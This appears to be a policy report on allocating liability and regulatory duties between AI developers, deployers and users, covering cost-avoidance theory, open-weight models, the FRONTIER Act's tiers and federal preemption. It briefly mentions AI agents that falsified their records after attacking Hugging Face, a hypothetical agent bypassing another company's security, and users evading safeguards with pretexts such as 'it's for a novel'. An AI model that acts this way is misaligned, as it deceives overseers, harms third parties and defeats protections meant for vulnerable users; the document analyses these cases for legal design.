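A law on deaths linked to chatbots would cover ChatGPT whether it bound developers or deployers, because OpenAI is both. The choice matters much more when a start-up builds a companion app on another company's model. The start-up knows that many of its customers are teenagers, while the developer knows how the model tends to respond when someone mentions suicide.

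### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American judge and legal scholar, developed the best-known principle for deciding which party should answer for a harm. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted accident law to minimise the combined cost of accidents, preventing them, spreading the losses and running the courts. The law should therefore make the *cheapest cost avoider* pay, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

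Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts look for the party best placed to decide whether avoiding accidents would cost less than the accidents themselves, "and to act on that decision once it is made". A court would not have to decide whether that party had been careless. The party would pay for the accidents either way, so it could work out for itself which precautions were worth buying.

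In 2003 a court in Venice used this reasoning in the case of a girl who was badly hurt when she fell against the glass wall of her school gym. The court found the education authorities negligent, and added that its decision made economic sense because the authorities were best placed to control the risk. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, as it did after the accident, while the girl could have protected herself only by skipping the class.

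AI cases are often less clear. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which precaution would have been cheapest.

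*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that this uncertainty can make people less safe. Suppose a filter would cost either the developer or the deployer $3 million and would prevent $4 million of expected harm. If each company thinks a court is equally likely to blame either of them, each expects to pay $2 million in damages, so neither spends $3 million on the filter. A regulator can solve this by requiring one of them to install the filter and fining it if it doesn't, whether or not anyone is hurt.

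Their model assumes an ideal regulator and a harm that either party could prevent alone. Two imperfect AI safeguards are often better than one, so a legislature may want to impose duties on both companies. But it should specify what each company must do, because a vague shared duty lets each one hope that the other will act.

Sometimes a developer and a deployer both take proper care and somebody still gets hurt. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that dividing such a loss can work better than placing it all on one side, for instance when both are similarly able to avoid the risk. Sharing the loss need not make companies careless if only those that took proper care are allowed to share it. It also gives both companies a reason to consider whether to offer a risky product at all.

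### Three tests

Calabresi's principle has two tests, knowledge and ability to act. For AI, it needs a third test of whether the law can reach the party. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that ordinary enforcement requires an identifiable defendant who is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay damages or serve a sentence.

The knowledge test should cover what a company could find out at little expense as well as what it already knows. Otherwise a developer could escape a duty by not testing its model. The table shows how the tests apply to the four invented cases from the beginning.

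| Case | Who can most cheaply learn of the risk? | Who can prevent the harm? | Whom can the law reach? | Who should bear the main duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist makes a pathogen | Developer, by testing before release | Developer, with safeguards or by withholding the model; suppliers, by screening orders | Developer and suppliers; the terrorist perhaps only after the attack | Developer |
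| An agent breaks into another company | Developer, for the model's habits; deployer, for the task and the access it granted | Both | Both | Shared |
| A companion chatbot encourages self-harm | Developer, for the model's tendencies; deployer, for its customers and their conversations | Both | Both, unless the deployer is anonymous or abroad | Deployer for the product; developer for the tendency |
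| A screening tool marks down women | Employer, from its results; vendor, from the training data | Both | Both | Employer for the use; vendor for the tool |

In the pathogen case, only the developer can test the model with its safeguards off before anyone outside the company has access. A deployer that sells a homework app has neither the experts nor any reason to test whether the model can help someone make weapons.

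Suppliers can also help prevent biological attacks. Wang and Barocas describe an attacker who starts with a malicious intention, moves from a design to a genome to a live organism, and must then grow, test and release it. The later steps require materials and laboratories, so suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. But Wang and Barocas warn that AI might find a way to make a weapon from materials that nobody controls. Duties on suppliers are therefore useful in addition to duties on developers, but relying on suppliers alone would be risky.

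The hiring case is nearly the reverse. The employer can see who applied, whom the tool rejected and how much its managers rely on the scores. The vendor, which counts as the developer because it trained the tool, knows what data went into it. If the vendor had built the tool on a general-purpose model, that model's developer would know the least about the job and the applicants. Colorado's repealed act at least placed duties on the right parties, employers and vendors.

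### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Rules on models bind developers, while rules on uses mostly bind deployers and users. The best argument for regulating uses is that nobody can test a general model for every application. Wang and Barocas contrast a general model with a tool that predicts one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay. An evaluator can hold back some past cases from the training data, use the tool to predict their outcomes, and count its mistakes. This test has an obvious target and covers the tool's intended use, and another evaluator can repeat it.

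A general model has no single task to test, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that are very different from the work people use models for. The results can also change when a deployer words its instructions differently or trains the model further. A hiring tool could therefore be biased even if the developer found no sign of bias when it tested the underlying model.

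Rules on models also tend to rely on technical thresholds, which can pick out the wrong systems. A training-compute threshold might exclude a small disinformation bot but include a large climate model. Companies can also design around a technical definition. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be no safer.

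Regulators can set much more specific requirements when they know how an AI system will be used. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest maximum error rates for medical diagnosis and bias thresholds for hiring, which an agency could check against real results. Agencies that already oversee medicines, cars or employment have some of the necessary staff and powers. But a health chatbot that also answers insurance questions may face conflicting rules from two agencies, while another product may be covered by neither. Agencies can also become too close to the industries they supervise.

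Users are harder to regulate. Punishing a person who posts a deepfake puts responsibility on someone who could easily have chosen not to, and leaves developers free to offer general tools. But punishment comes only after the harm, and the person may be anonymous or in another country. Harsh or vague penalties could also deter journalists from testing models to expose their faults.

Critics of use-based rules reply that some capabilities are too dangerous to leave to whoever ends up with the model. The danger depends partly on the user, since detailed knowledge of viruses can also help people develop vaccines. But if millions of people can use a model, a few may want to kill, and a deployer often can't tell which. Once an attacker has released a pathogen, it is too late to regulate how he used the model.

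A dangerous capability is easier to test for than discrimination in one respect. Testers can show that a model can help make a weapon by getting that help from it once, but to measure discrimination they need to know how often it will happen, which depends on the product and the people it is used to assess. Passing a test for dangerous capabilities doesn't prove that a model is safe, though, so rules on models need other safeguards too.

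Wang and Barocas, who generally favour regulating uses, accept rules on the technology itself under three conditions:

- rules on uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

They think biological weapons may qualify. They also think fake intimate images of real people may qualify, because image generators produce them instantly and cheaply, and victims struggle to get them removed. They suggest requiring developers to build in filters, though they admit that people have evaded existing ones.

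These conditions narrow the dispute, but they also challenge the minimal core. The frontier laws don't treat fake intimate images as a catastrophic risk. If such images justify a duty on developers, the size of a harm can't be the only reason to make developers answer for it. Hiring discrimination would probably fail the first condition, since a regulator can examine how employers use their tools.

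### When a deployer changes the model

Deployers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Suppose the companion start-up fine-tunes a general model on thousands of affectionate conversations. The model becomes warmer but also more likely to agree with a user who says that life isn't worth living. The original developer may never learn what the start-up did, and the start-up may know little about how the developer built the model.

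Wang and Barocas explain that under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal role of a provider, the Act's term for the company behind a system. This keeps the two companies from simply blaming each other. But "substantially" is hard to define, and a start-up that modifies another company's model can't explain how the other company trained it. It would be fairer to make the start-up answer for its own changes and the model's new purpose.

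Product law has a similar rule for components. A company that makes sound brake pads is not normally liable because someone else fits them to a badly designed car. It is liable if the pads themselves are defective or if it took a substantial part in designing the car. Wang and Barocas doubt that this rule will work for AI and expect expensive lawsuits, because fine-tuning changes the component itself and nobody can separate the two companies' contributions afterwards.

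Investigators could still run the same scripted conversations through the original and the modified model. If both encourage self-harm, the original developer should have dealt with the problem. If only the modified one does, the start-up is the more likely cause.

This comparison would not settle every case. If a small amount of harmless-looking training routinely destroys a safeguard, the original developer could have discovered that before release. It should then warn deployers or strengthen the safeguard. The start-up should still test the finished product, since it is the only company that knows what the product is for.

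### When an agent acts on its own

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy vast amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user and the developer both have plausible excuses, since the user asked for nothing unlawful and did not supervise the copying, and the developer can argue that it supplied a general tool with many lawful uses.

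Curl and Rozenshtein write that under a recent California law, AB 316, defendants can't avoid responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously. The injured person still has to show which defendant did something wrong.

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to start by examining which goals an agent pursued, which consequences it could predict and which safety measures it had. Courts would then divide the blame among the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users who made choices about the agent. This would require reliable records, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their records.

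The same article's comparison with Roman law may be more useful to legislators. A Roman master who ordered a slave to make a deal was fully liable for it. If the master had only given the slave a fund to manage, he was liable only up to the value of the fund. A deployer's responsibility could similarly grow with the access it gives an agent. Capping liability at the agent's budget would work badly for break-ins, though, because an agent with a budget of $100 can do millions of dollars of damage.

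In the hypothetical break-in, the deployer should answer for giving the agent more access than a routine job required and for failing to monitor it. The developer should answer for a model that tends to bypass another company's security when it blocks a task. A developer can look for that tendency across thousands of test tasks, while a deployer that has seen only successful demonstrations can't easily discover it. The user who assigned the job should be responsible only if he asked for the break-in or ignored clear signs of it.

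### When a user defeats the safeguards

Traditional product law often excused a manufacturer if someone else misused the product. In the Cato Institute's example, a customer could recover damages if a Coke bottle exploded as he opened it, but not if he had misused the bottle or another person had shaken it. Courts are similarly reluctant to blame telephone makers for crimes that people plan by phone.

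Frontier laws already depart from this approach by requiring developers to plan for terrorists and other criminals, so deliberate misuse can't always excuse the developer. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that responsibility should shift from the deployer to the user when misuse is sophisticated and the company could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented it. The same rule is a sensible starting point for developers.

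Suppose a boy gets an image model to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude by claiming it is for an art project. The trick is well known and the developer could have blocked it, so the boy's bad intent should not relieve the developer of responsibility. Now suppose a fraudster spends a month finding an unknown flaw in a chatbot and exploits it to write a few deceptive emails. The developer had little chance of preventing this, and the police can deal with the fraudster.

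If a terrorist used the same unknown flaw to get help with a pathogen, punishing him would come too late. This is a reason to require more precautions from the developer, such as searching harder for flaws and monitoring for suspicious use. But a developer that took every required precaution has met its duty even if a terrorist succeeds, although a legislature might still make it pay for the damage under strict liability.

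Several parties can also be responsible for the same harm. For images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful in any context, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest *joint and several liability* across the whole chain of production. A victim could recover the full loss from any of the responsible parties, leaving them to argue among themselves over who should finally pay. The companies could not escape liability by pointing to the criminal's guilt.

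A company that blames the user for deliberately getting around a safeguard has an especially poor excuse when the safeguard exists to protect that user. A suicidal teenager might get around a chatbot's safeguard by claiming that his questions are for a novel, but a company that builds a safeguard for people in despair should expect some of them to try to evade it.

### Broad duties for deployers, a short list for developers

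A deployer that works in a known setting can reasonably have broad duties. An employer, for example, can check its hiring tool for discrimination, protect applicants' data and give them a way to complain, because it knows who the applicants are and what the tool decides. A developer of a general model can't foresee every setting where the model will be used. Its duties to prevent harm are easier to justify if they cover a short list of dangers that it can find in the model itself.

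That list should also include harms short of catastrophe, such as self-harm encouraged by a model. Each death is far below the thresholds in the frontier laws, but the model's tendency to encourage self-harm could appear in every product built on it. Suppose that 500 deployers would each need a $50,000 filter, at a total cost of $25 million, while the developer could correct the model once for $5 million. The developer would then be the cheapest avoider. Many deployers would also lack the access needed to correct the model, so their filters would only hide the tendency.

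Rules on uses would miss part of this harm. Illinois has banned AI therapy chatbots, but a lonely person can confide in a general chatbot that nobody sells as a therapist. A developer can have its model talk to simulated users in distress, count how often the model encourages self-harm, and repeat the test with instructions that deployers commonly give. The results would reveal a fault that the developer could try to fix, though they would not predict the number of deaths.

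A general duty to prevent psychological harm would be much harder to apply. Curl and Rozenshtein note that heavy use can look like addiction, that many things affect a person's mental health, and that the companies often control the data needed to investigate. Chatbots may also help people who have no other support, so a model that ended every conversation about sadness could do harm. Developers should therefore have a specific duty to test whether their models encourage self-harm, reduce any encouragement they find, and tell deployers what remains.

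The deployer would still choose the safeguards that depend on the product and its customers, since a developer could not sensibly choose them for everyone. It could check ages, limit session length or require breaks, much as British gambling regulators require reminders of how long a customer has been playing. It could also avoid giving an AI companion a personality that discourages users from talking to their parents.

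These duties depend on what a company does, so one company can have both sets. OpenAI would have the developer's short list of duties for its models and the deployer's broad duties for ChatGPT. The largest AI companies would therefore still have to prevent everyday harms in the products they run themselves, even if the law limited what developers must prevent.

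## Should small and open-weight developers owe the same duties as the largest companies?

Developers with the same role may employ twenty people or thousands. They may run their models on their own servers or release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. Legislators writing a frontier law have to decide how much the duties should depend on a company's size and on how it releases its models.

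### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier law should apply to large developers as companies rather than mainly to particular models or uses. Under their sample wording, the law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The law could therefore apply to a company that hasn't finished training a model.

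Their first premise is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which got better results by reasoning for longer before it answered. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at maths and coding, although its training almost certainly used fewer than SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 at both.

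Compute is also getting harder to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the compute that one model uses to generate training data for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they expect states to answer them differently and companies near the threshold to prefer whichever answer keeps them below it.

Their second premise is that rules on uses come too late for the most worrying risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can hardly detect this and may be the victims. Rules on uses can also affect far more people than intended. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered any AI decision with a material effect on access to a job, so an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media. Courts might have rejected that reading, but the employer would have had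 to rely on them to do so.

The last premise is that companies are easier to keep track of than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a legislator can more easily identify the firms that spend billions than the training method that matters this year. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's own processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drugs are different because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it riskier, so the law can reasonably concentrate on the drug.

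### What a list of models misses

A law that only required AI companies to test each new model would miss dangers that don't come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build its own powerful model. An employee might sabotage the systems that check for dangerous behaviour, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to restrain them.

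Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that has a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might pass its own test, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A duty to assess the company's activities as a whole would require someone to consider the two models together.

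Internal use is the clearest gap in rules that take effect when a model goes on sale. A developer could use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or build the next model, exposing the public to risks from a product that was never on sale. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would make large developers report on the risks of internal use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wants risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successor.

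Regulating the company also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model would have to define which adjustments count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any major new capability they have found, and again before any decision that could greatly increase the risk. Anthropic's proposal for reports on remaining risk every six months is similar.

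How strict the duties should be is a separate question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an entity-based law could require anything from disclosure to constant inspections like those in the nuclear industry. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act is at the strict end. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. The proposal doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear how small a business could be and still need a charter.

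### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it places more duties on larger companies. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July has three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
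|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A company must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. Once the act's initial grace periods are over, a company that enters a higher tier has 90 days to comply.

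The bill's sponsors changed the tests over the summer. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the June discussion draft defined large developers by revenue above $500 million, the same figure as in SB 53. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July bill, says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that it covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, not start-ups.

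Anthropic (2026) would set the compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A developer above it would be covered if it either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The difference between "and" and "or" matters for a rich laboratory that sells nothing. The table applies the proposals to four hypothetical developers, all of whose revenue comes from AI.

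| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant: 3 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion revenue and $8 billion AI spending a year | Large | Very large | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without a product: 3 × 10^26, no revenue, $2 billion spending a year | Lighter duties only | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient large company: 5 × 10^25, $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion spending a year | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
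| Efficient start-up: 5 × 10^25, $200 million revenue, $300 million spending a year | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A laboratory without a product could use a very dangerous model internally for years and never owe the federal government a safety framework. Congress could fix this by making high spending enough to qualify a company for the large tier.

Real companies are harder to place because they seldom publish their training compute or separate the cost of developing models from the cost of running them. Alphabet and Meta earn far more than $5 billion and have almost certainly spent more than $10 billion on AI development in three years, so they would be in the top tier if they have trained a model above the compute threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic very probably belong there too. Amazon is rich enough, but it is less clear whether any of its own models used enough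 compute. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere might be in the middle tier, the lowest tier or no tier at all.

A company might try to avoid the higher tiers by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. To prevent such splitting, the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending. But its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", so a company could argue that a subsidiary it owns directly isn't an affiliate. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily correct.

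The tiers may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

### What compliance costs a small firm

Suppose writing a safety framework, running tests and paying an auditor costs $2 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 20% for one that earns $10 million. If a broader law added separate programmes for discrimination, privacy and manipulation at $1 million each, the total would rise to $5 million, or 1% of the larger company's revenue and 50% of the smaller one's.

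Broad duties are especially hard on small firms because some compliance costs don't fall with a firm's size. Such duties could leave the market to the companies that legislators worry about most. A firm with one model has less to test than a firm with twenty, but it still needs a competent tester, and a specialist in weapons risks charges small clients the same rates as large ones.

Revenue can also make a start-up look poorer than it is. A company that only just qualified as large under the FRONTIER Act might earn about $17 million a year, and the $2 million programme would take 12% of that. But it would also be spending an average of $333 million a year on AI development, mostly with investors' money, and the programme would add only 0.6% to that. This is a good reason to use spending as a test, since a firm with that budget can afford a safety framework.

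The FRONTIER Act's penalties make less allowance for small developers. Even in the lowest tier, a developer that failed to publish a required report could owe up to $1 million a day. A firm that earns $10 million a year could lose all of it in ten days, while the same fine would have little effect on the largest companies. A court could set a lower fine, but Anthropic's proposal to scale penalties with revenue would address this disparity more reliably.

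Industry groups also object to the cost of complying with different state laws. Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argues that inconsistent requirements could fall most heavily on smaller businesses, and that some might withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His examples included a conflict between age-verification rules and personal-data rules. This worry is reasonable for broad laws, but it applies much less to the state frontier laws, which spare small developers the heaviest duties and use nearly the same definitions as one another.

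### When dangerous models become cheap

Size is a useful test only while the most dangerous models are expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 5 × 10^25 after eight months and 10^25 after about 27 months. Anthropic's lower threshold would then cover such a model for a little over two years longer than the FRONTIER Act's.

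The estimate is only a rough guide to danger because it measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone make a weapon. The Under Secretary must consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, but the thresholds can only go up. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore stay outside the law even if it became dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law covering only the largest developers would be inadequate if many companies behind the frontier could build models that help with biological weapons. They consider this the more worrying objection to their approach and admit they have no very good answer to it. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure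 more resilient to attacks.

Duties on the largest companies would still give regulators some warning. If those companies are usually the first to reach a dangerous capability, their tests show what smaller developers may be able to do later. The warning could be short, though. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind, and the gap may have changed since. A legislature could not write a new law in three months, so it would have to authorize an agency in advance to extend a few duties to smaller firms.

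A developer's duties could depend on what its models can do. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a threshold would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, though less so if someone else tested the models.

Publicly funded testing would also solve much of the cost problem. Anthropic wants a government agency to be able to evaluate models itself. The June discussion draft would have given the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, up from $15 million, partly to test frontier systems, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If such a centre tested small developers' models for weapons assistance, a start-up would have to cooperate and, if its model did badly, improve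 its safeguards. It wouldn't have to pay for a compliance department to find out that its model was harmless.

Lack of money is a good reason to excuse a small firm from filing a quarterly report, but not from the duty to keep its model from helping someone start an epidemic, because the number of people at risk depends on the model, not on the size of the company that trained it.

### Publishing the weights

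Open weights raise a different problem from size, since an open-weight developer can be as enormous as Meta. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, suspend a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to the copies that other people hold. It can warn those people and offer a better version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

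Before release, an open-weight developer can take almost all the precautions available to a developer that keeps its weights private. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, protect the weights from theft and test the model. The tests need to be harder, because users can remove safeguards or train the model on new material. Testers should therefore try both and assess what an attacker could achieve with a modest budget.

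American bills differ in how they treat open-weight models. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies under their own control. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a *substantial modification*, which requires a new public report before or at the time of release. Rep. Trahan's office lists no separate tier for open-weight developers in its summary of the bill. The Secretary of Commerce could use an emergency order to stop a developer from distributing a model, but the order would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

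Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office made a more generous promise about the June draft, saying it would concentrate transparency reporting at the frontier and exempt "open source-developers, startups, and lower resourced organizations". This treats openness as a sign of few resources. It often is, but Meta has ample resources, so this would be a strange reason to exempt it. The draft also called for studies of AI and cybersecurity that focused on open-source models, according to IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026).

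The FRONTIER Act also leaves unclear whether small firms that build on open-weight models owe its duties. It counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $5,000 adapting it to answer questions about tax. The Act could be read to mean that the start-up has now trained a frontier model and owes the duties of the lowest tier, or that only the original developer has. SB 1047 was clearer because it set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and Congress could do the same.

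The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, excuses developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption covers small open models but not those with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties whether the weights are open or closed. Those are the most capable models, and it matters most for them that nobody can recall released copies.

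Open-model developers say that openness improves safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2024 letter that open models should be safer because many outsiders can examine them.

Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that somebody can repair. If an outsider finds that an open model writes insecure code, the developer can publish a better version, and honest users will want it. But a new version would do little to prevent misuse if the outsider finds that the model can help make a pathogen, because the people who would use it for that are the least likely to update.

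For open-weight developers, the law would do better to replace the continuing duties to monitor and withdraw models with a stricter test before release, at least for weapons and serious cyberattacks. Imposing the continuing duties would in effect ban open release, while simply waiving them would give companies a reason to publish weights to escape them. The risk of discrimination or misinformation would usually not justify a ban on release, since whoever deploys the model can still deal with much of the harm.

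Developers could also release a model in stages, first offering it only on their own servers, then spending several months watching how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. The FRONTIER Act's separate report at the time of release would fit this sequence well. The delay would reveal common kinds of misuse, but not the plans of an attacker who waited for the weights.

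## Who governs the harms a narrow law leaves out?

A federal law limited to catastrophes would not cover harms from hiring tools, companion chatbots or fake nudes. State legislatures, courts and industry regulators could still deal with those harms, unless Congress stopped them. Whether the federal law overrides state law may therefore matter more to most people than which catastrophes it covers.

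### Floors and ceilings

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. A federal *floor* sets minimum duties and lets states demand more, while a federal *ceiling* prevents states from demanding more than federal law does.

Suppose Congress makes developers test for weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a state already makes them test whether their models encourage self-harm. The same federal duties could leave the state's requirement in place or end it, depending on how the federal law treats state laws. If the federal law is a floor, developers must run all the tests. If it is a ceiling, the result depends on which state laws it blocks. If it blocks only state laws on the three dangers it covers, developers must still run the self-harm test. If it blocks every state law on how developers build and test models, they no longer have to run that test,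 and no federal requirement replaces it.

A federal ceiling can leave even some catastrophic harms uncovered. Anthropic's framework lists biological weapons but not chemical ones, while the state laws cover both. If Congress copied that list into a floor, California could still require developers to address the risk of nerve agents, but if Congress made it a ceiling on all state frontier laws, no state could do so until Congress changed the law.

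Most proposals would leave in place ordinary lawsuits and general laws, such as those against discrimination. But a right to sue does little for people who never suspect that an AI tool harmed them.

### What each proposal would do to state law

President Trump wants federal AI rules that states cannot exceed. Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* how Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and a month later signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Jung argues that displacing state laws will still take a bipartisan compromise in Congress. An earlier attempt, the moratorium proposed in 2025, offered the states' defenders very little. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing", apart from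 laws that apply generally.

OpenAI's June blueprint offers more in exchange. It recommends "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the provisions shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws, builds on them, and then displaces state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would remain free to act on youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that courts will have to define that quoted phrase about risks if Congress doesn't. It also notes that the blueprint leaves privacy, discrimination and fraud to whatever laws survive, without specifying which ones.

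The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would have displaced a much wider range of state laws for three years, covering any that were "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *Development* included choosing the goals of training, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to deploy. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

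The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan expected the draft to "federalize" the three state frontier laws. It also expected the draft to displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would develop voluntary standards in place of the watermarking duty, so the federal ceiling would remove a binding rule without creating a new one.

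Bullock, who works on AI law at LawAI, thinks the draft would displace many more laws than that. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. But courts tend to look at what a state law does as well as its wording. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, so California instead banned the sale of meat from pigs slaughtered in ways it disapproved of. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses.

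By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots could count as a law on development if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock therefore thinks the draft might displace state laws that protect children from chatbots, such as Idaho's. He also thinks it would almost certainly displace Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas act that, among other things, bans developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had said the draft would preserve laws on such material.

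### A narrower ceiling in July

The FRONTIER Act replaced the draft in July. According to the text the U.S. House of Representatives published, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and apply general laws. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at closely related frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

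This is much closer to an even exchange, since the bill would create federal duties in all three areas. But its wording on incidents is broader than the sponsors' description, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. A state might therefore be unable to make developers report that a medical chatbot had given adults dangerous advice. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises this concern about AI harms to patients and consumers in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The exception for minors would protect a state law specifically about children.

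The ceiling may also cover companies that have no federal duties. The bill's duties start at 10^26 operations, but the definition of "artificial intelligence developer" that it applies to state law has no size threshold. Federal law might therefore require no safety plan from the developer of a smaller but dangerous model, and also bar a state from requiring one. A state could argue that smaller models fall outside the ceiling because the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. Both readings are plausible, and Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

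None of the three areas includes a plain duty to prevent harm, so a state could apparently still pass the strictest parts of SB 1047, such as the duty of reasonable care or the requirement to be able to shut a model down. As worded, the federal bill would displace the light state laws that already exist but leave room for stricter new ones. Developers would argue that a stricter state law conflicts with the federal scheme, and they might win.

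Timing is another problem. Carson's group points out that the ceiling would apply immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill also gives large developers a year from enactment to publish a safety framework. During that year, California could be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, and developers would not yet owe a federal one. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal counterpart takes effect.

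### From ceiling to floor

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a different exchange, in which a bill would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge that in federal court.

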